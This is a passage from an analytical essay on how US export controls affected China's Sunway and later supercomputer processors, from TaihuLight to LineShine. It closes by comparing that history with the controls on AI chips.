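The best evidence from the years between comes from a talk that NUDT's Yutong Lu gave in Japan in early 2014. Hemsoth (2014), in *Peek into China’s Plans for Top Supercomputer Shows No Slowdown*, reported from it that Sunway processors were "a key item on the funding agenda", five months before the notice to Intel. Hemsoth expected a new generation of the 16-core chip that year, but thought it unlikely to come close to providing the boost that Tianhe-2 needed. That even the specialist press expected a modest update helps explain why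 a 260-core chip in 2016 looked like a sudden reaction to the ban.

The plan for a 100-petaflop machine in Wuxi became public only in mid-2015, after the listing. Scientific Computing World reported then that the machine would use the next Sunway processor and should be running within a year. The magazine said the American embargo had encouraged the development of NUDT's accelerator, but did not connect the embargo with Wuxi's chip.

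Qian made the same distinction in slides from 2016. According to the slides, officials approved the second phase of Tianhe-2, with Knights Landing chips, in July 2014, and the embargo then forced a change of plan. Qian reported no such change for TaihuLight. The July approval also shows that, just before the notice, the state was willing to buy American processors for one of its two 100-petaflop machines while it was paying for a domestic supercomputer processor under the same 863 project.

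### What the ban could still have changed

The Wuxi papers support the judgement in TOP500's article on TaihuLight's debut that the embargo spurred a wider domestic effort but "probably didn't impact the TaihuLight timeline". That conclusion is harder to support if the embargo is dated to August 2014 rather than April 2015, the date in the article, but it still holds given the state of the design in October 2014.

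Michael Feldman, who wrote that article, gave a different account seven months later, in January 2017. He wrote that the embargo had accelerated China's chip-making and called TaihuLight "the most visible payoff". Neither article offers evidence for its view of the timing, but the dates of the Wuxi papers support the earlier one.

The evidence that the ban affected wider Chinese policy is stronger. Qian's 2016 slides describe the exascale programme that followed the 863 project. One stated motive was to develop supercomputers with "self-controllable technologies", which Qian calls "a lesson learnt from the recent embargo regulation". Planners submitted the proposal in early 2015, and the government approved it at the end of that year. The programme began in February 2016, when TaihuLight was already in place in Wuxi.

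The chip's dates do not rule out that the ban affected TaihuLight in other ways, such as by making it larger. The machine has 40 cabinets of 1,024 processors each, and its builders could have settled the number of cabinets quite late. Once Tianhe-2 had lost its Intel chips, a machine in Wuxi was China's only way to reach 100 petaflop/s anywhere near the 2015 target, which would have been a good reason to give Wuxi more money or a higher priority. But no published budget shows money from the cancelled Intel order, which Trader pointed to, moving to Wuxi, and no known document gives an earlier, smaller plan for TaihuLight.

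The ban might also have protected the chip from cancellation. Chinese supercomputer builders had dropped a domestic processor before. According to Qian's 2010 slides, the computing unit of the Dawning 6000 would run on Loongson, a Chinese processor, and would be complete in 2011. Scientific Computing World reported in 2015 that the machine had used Intel and Nvidia chips instead, and called the episode a "false dawn". Wuxi might have made the same choice if Intel's chips had stayed available, though this seems less likely for the Sunway team because it had already delivered BlueLight with its own processors and had never depended on Intel for the new machine. Still, the embargo would have made it harder for anyone in Beijing to argue for a switch to Intel.

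A broader reply is that China started the Sunway line long before 2015 because it feared American controls. On this view, the 2015 listing only added another reason for a policy that earlier controls had already produced. The fear would have been reasonable, since the United States had restricted sales of fast processors to Chinese military users since 2003. The ministry's announcement of TaihuLight has "independent and controllable" in its title, and Computerworld described BlueLight in 2011 as a major step in breaking China's reliance on Western technology.

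The sources also mention other reasons for China to want its own processors. Scientific Computing World wrote that the 863 Program was meant to free China from financial obligations for foreign technology. TechCentral.ie quoted a Chinese speaker who said that taking first place had given them "a lot of drive". Qian's 2016 slides trace the 863 Program's first computing projects, in 1987, to the influence of a Japanese government project on intelligent computers. Fear of export controls was probably also a motive, but no public record from the early years of the Sunway line shows how much it mattered.

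## How well the chip replaced American ones, and what came later

Even if China would have built the SW26010 without the ban, export controls could still have put China at a disadvantage. On this view, Chinese processors only partly replace American ones, because they match the headline speed but do worse on harder work, need more programming, or depend on foreign factories. The obvious comparison for the SW26010 is Knights Landing, the Intel chip that NUDT had wanted, which came out at about the same time.

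### Fast arithmetic and slow memory

The SW26010 and Intel's Knights Landing have similar peak speeds, but the SW26010's main memory delivers only 136.5 gigabytes a second, against about 490 for Knights Landing's fast memory. Dongarra divided each chip's arithmetic speed by its memory speed and got 22.4 operations per byte for the SW26010 and 7.05 for Knights Landing.

This ratio is the number of operations a program must carry out on each byte it fetches to keep the chip fully busy. Adding two long lists of numbers falls far short of it, because each addition reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one, moving 24 bytes for a single operation. The SW26010 would run this task at less than 6 gigaflop/s, about 0.2 percent of its peak, while Knights Landing would run it at about 20 gigaflop/s.

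LINPACK suits such a chip much better because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes 2 billion operations on 24 megabytes of data, or about 83 operations per byte. TaihuLight reached 74 percent of its peak on LINPACK but only 0.3 percent on HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data and is closer to many scientific programs.

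But low HPCG scores are normal. The much newer American machines El Capitan and Frontier reach 0.6 and 0.7 percent of peak, and Japan's Fugaku reaches 2.8 percent, according to Dongarra's 2026 report. Knights Landing's advantage was also limited, because its fast memory held only 16 gigabytes. Data beyond that came from ordinary memory at about 90 gigabytes a second, which is slower than the SW26010's memory.

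The ban does not explain the chip's slow memory, because the prototype design of October 2014 already relied on ordinary memory. The designers then tripled the arithmetic speed but raised the memory speed by only a third. They may have had no supplier for faster memory or wanted to save money.

### The cost of rewriting software

An ordinary program would run on TaihuLight unchanged, but only on the management cores, which supply about 3 percent of the chip's peak performance. To use the other 256 cores, programmers had to restructure their code around the scratchpads and the direct transfers between cores, which *Massively Scaling Seismic Processing on Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer* (2019) lists among the most effective techniques.

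Dongarra's slides give two examples of the effort. The Community Atmosphere Model, a widely used climate program, grew from 20,000 lines to 100,000 and took ten people. A program that simulates changes in the internal structure of materials grew from 12,000 lines to 20,000 and took three people plus help from the centre. The centre had 20 people to help all its users.

By September 2016, three months after the machine's debut, 35 programs already ran on it, 18 of them on half the machine and six on all of it. Three of that year's six finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for achievements in supercomputing, had used TaihuLight. They simulated the atmosphere, ocean waves and changes in materials, which showed that the machine could do more than run LINPACK. But NRCPC, which built TaihuLight, was a partner in all three projects, and an ordinary research group would not have had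 that help.

Moving software to Sunway machines also became easier over time. In *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) moved a full model of the atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice to TaihuLight's successor in about three weeks. They adapted over 80 percent of the code with new tools that avoided most manual changes. This followed eight years of work on Sunway machines, including earlier versions that required heavy rewriting.

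Some of this effort would have been needed with Intel's chip too. Duan and colleagues recount that an American climate project, E3SM, tuned its code for Knights Landing and made it four times faster, but the chip then became obsolete. Wuxi's programmers at least got a successor chip with a similar design.

### The listings of 2019 and 2021

The United States extended its restrictions to China's other supercomputer builders in two steps. The first came in June 2019, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) added the Jiangnan institute, Sugon and three related chip companies, including Hygon, to the list. The rule named Jiangnan, Sugon and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build an exascale computer.

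In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven more organisations: the national centres in Wuxi, Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou, the Shanghai design centre credited with the SW26010, Sunway Microelectronics, and Phytium, a processor company in Tianjin. Both rules set a presumption of denial for export licence applications. By 2019 NUDT's entry had the same policy, which replaced the case-by-case review set in 2015.

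Both rules also contain evidence about how much China still relied on American goods. According to the 2019 rule, NUDT had kept buying them after its listing, under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University and from four addresses not on the list. The 2021 rule listed the seven organisations on the grounds that they had bought American items for work that supported China's military or weapons programmes. It does not specify the items, but the alleged purchases are hard to reconcile with the slogan "Anything but from the US" in Dongarra's slides.

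The restrictions also led outsiders to learn less about Chinese machines. According to Tom's Hardware, China stopped submitting its fastest systems to the TOP500 around 2021, after the Entity List additions, and Chinese researchers told Dongarra that they were not allowed to submit them. In *ISC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026), a supercomputing specialist, describes a talk by James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University that matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with institutions on the Entity List. He concluded that the United States had in effect turned the ranking into a "hitlist".

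China had 18 systems on the November 2026 list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Ten years earlier, China had been narrowly ahead. Because China withheld machines from the list, this drop is a poor guide to its computing power.

### The Sunway successor

NRCPC's next large machine never appeared on the TOP500, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from scientific papers. It has at least 107,520 SW26010-Pro processors and a peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, twelve times TaihuLight's. Its location is uncertain. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* places it in Wuxi, but Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, places it "(maybe)" in Qingdao.

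The SW26010-Pro enlarges the SW26010 from four groups of cores to six and has a peak of 14.03 teraflop/s. Its memory delivers 307.2 gigabytes a second, so a program needs to do about 46 operations per byte it moves to or from memory to keep the chip busy, twice as many as on the SW26010. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021), a paper by scientists who used the whole machine, calls its memory, like its predecessor's, "relatively modest".

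The builders had expected this weakness to persist. In February 2021 The Next Platform reported that they forecast about 700 petaflop/s on LINPACK and just over 3 on HPCG for a slightly smaller version. The HPCG result would be 0.3 percent of peak, the same share as TaihuLight's.

The Next Platform reports that the Chinese company SMIC made the SW26010-Pro on a 14-nanometre process, but gives no source. A year earlier, the same site had inferred SMIC's role from the company's production schedule. SMIC is a plausible manufacturer, since it had been making 14-nanometre chips in volume since 2019. If it did make the chip, China could both design and manufacture a chip for an exascale machine by 2021.

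The new chip came too early to be a response to the 2021 listing. Its builders had published the general design before April 2021, and scientists were using the whole machine by that October. The 2015 embargo is a more likely influence, because Qian named it as a motive for the exascale programme. That programme covered three competing designs, from NRCPC, NUDT and Sugon. Two of the resulting machines, NRCPC's and NUDT's Tianhe-3, are known from scientific papers. Both were still in use in 2026, when *Unfolding an Atomistic World* reported simulations of reactor steel on them. Sugon, which had planned to use licensed AMD technology, had the most to lose from the 2019 listing.

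### LineShine

China returned to first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s on LINPACK, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The machine uses about 47,000 LX2 processors, each with 304 cores, and has no graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in El Capitan and most other exascale computers.

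LineShine is a better test than TaihuLight of what China can do under export controls. Its hardware development began in 2023, two years after the United States listed the Shenzhen centre. The 2021 rule lists LineShine's builder, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, as an alias of that centre.

The LX2 largely fixes the Sunway chips' main weakness. Like Knights Landing, it has fast memory in its package. It has 32 gigabytes of this, along with 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

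| | Knights Landing | SW26010 | SW26010-Pro | LX2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, teraflop/s | 3.46 | 3.06 | 14.03 | 60.3 |
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | About 490 | 136.5 | 307.2 | About 4,000 |
| Operations per byte | 7 | 22 | 46 | 15 |
| HPCG, share of the machine's peak | – | 0.3% | 0.3% (forecast) | 0.8% |

LineShine also took first place on HPCG, with 22.0 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.4. It was less energy-efficient, at 52 gigaflop/s per watt on LINPACK to El Capitan's 61. Its weakest result was fourth place on HPL-MxP, a version of LINPACK that allows the less precise arithmetic common in AI. It scored 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's score. Experts told Reuters, in a story carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that LineShine's first place did not mean China had the world's fastest computer for AI.

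In April 2026 the centre's deputy director said that the machine had achieved "full-stack independence" (Ling, 2026, *China targets top spot in supercomputing with fully domestic, CPU-only machine*). That is hard to check, because the builders have not disclosed who made the LX2 or on what process. TechSpot reports that Huawei is thought to have designed it, and that it uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company. Lockwood suspects that the fast memory came from the Chinese company CXMT, because its size and speed fit a type that CXMT may have begun to ship in 2025. But he also thinks that foreign factories may have made or assembled part of the processor. If they did, LineShine would be evidence of gaps in the export controls as much as of Chinese manufacturing ability.

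The source of the machine's funding is also unclear. Dongarra told the New York Times he had heard in China that it was built without government money, and that its designers therefore felt free to submit it to the TOP500. Lockwood doubts this explanation because nobody has named another sponsor and the processor is too specialised to sell widely. He also heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission to submit the result.

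LineShine kept first place in November 2026. The top ten did not change, and TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had been reported.

### Nvidia products in Jinan

That same month, Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) described an order by the Jinan centre, which had been on the Entity List since 2021, for Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop AI computers. A Chinese government procurement notice of 17 June 2026 named the winning bidder but does not show whether the goods arrived.

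The order was worth only 148,500 yuan, about $22,000, which is enough for a few workstations. The notice gives the quantity as "one batch". Nvidia sells the DGX Spark openly in China, but the notice does not make clear whether the cards were the standard version, which needs a licence for any Chinese buyer, or a version made for the Chinese market. Selling either version to the Jinan centre would need a licence because the centre is on the list.

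The purchase suggests that a listed centre can still get small quantities of American hardware through a local dealer. It also suggests that at least one team in Jinan still preferred Nvidia for AI work five years after the listing, even with Chinese AI chips on the market. It does not show that a listed centre could buy enough for a supercomputer.

### Do the same lessons apply to AI chips?

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole, along with the machines that make advanced chips. Supporters and critics of these controls both have evidence from the years since.

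The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, makes the critics' case in *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It argues that the controls got Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, which Chinese planners had been unable to do. The government had pressed the companies for decades, but they preferred better foreign chips. The risk of losing foreign supplies changed their minds, and Chinese suppliers gained customers and income.

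CSIS's best evidence is the growth of Chinese companies that supply chipmaking machines. Before the controls tightened, they had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market, despite years of state support. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. CSIS also cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026. But the controls are not the only possible cause of this growth. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry since 2014 and has ordered some companies to replace foreign chips. CSIS also accepts that the controls on machines have kept China from making chips beyond the 7-nanometre generation, at least in the short run.

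The best reply for defenders of the controls comes from production figures by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. SMIC struggled to produce these chips under the controls, and Huawei relied heavily on more than 2.9 million dies, the silicon pieces at the heart of a chip, that the Taiwanese company TSMC made in violation of the controls. Even if every Ascend had needed two dies, Huawei's shipments for both years would have used only about 2.6 million. Much of the apparent replacement of American chips therefore came from a stock of foreign dies that better enforcement might have kept from Huawei.

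Defenders can also cite Huawei's phones. Huawei lost access to TSMC's leading processes in late 2020. According to SemiAnalysis, the company did not return to using its own phone processors until late 2023, and SMIC made them on a less advanced process than TSMC's.

Supercomputers are a poor guide to this market. LineShine needed about 47,000 processors in total, while Huawei shipped 17 times as many AI chips in 2025 alone. A factory that has to throw away most of the chips it makes can still supply one supercomputer if the state or another patient sponsor pays, but it would struggle to supply a whole industry at a competitive price. TaihuLight's 20 support staff could help a few dozen teams rewrite their programs, but thousands of companies with existing AI software would need far more help.

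The biggest difference is in manufacturing. The 2015 listing limited what four institutions could buy but did not restrict Chinese chip factories. The SW26010 needed only a 28-nanometre process, which was already several years old. TaihuLight therefore shows that Chinese engineers could design a competitive processor, but gives no evidence about whether China can make advanced chips without foreign machines. LineShine might provide that evidence if its builders disclose who made the LX2.

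But a mass market can also make replacement easier. The Sunway processors had few customers beyond the state's own supercomputers, so sales did little to fund better versions. Controls on AI chips give Chinese suppliers a large group of paying customers, the effect CSIS describes.

The November 2026 TOP500 list included a small sign of that wider market. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that China Telecom entered a commercial cloud system with processors from Hygon, which has been on the US Entity List since 2019, and accelerators from MetaX, another Chinese company. Hygon's chips had last appeared in the TOP500 in 2018. China Telecom may not have chosen Chinese chips freely, though, since CSIS reports that the government told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.
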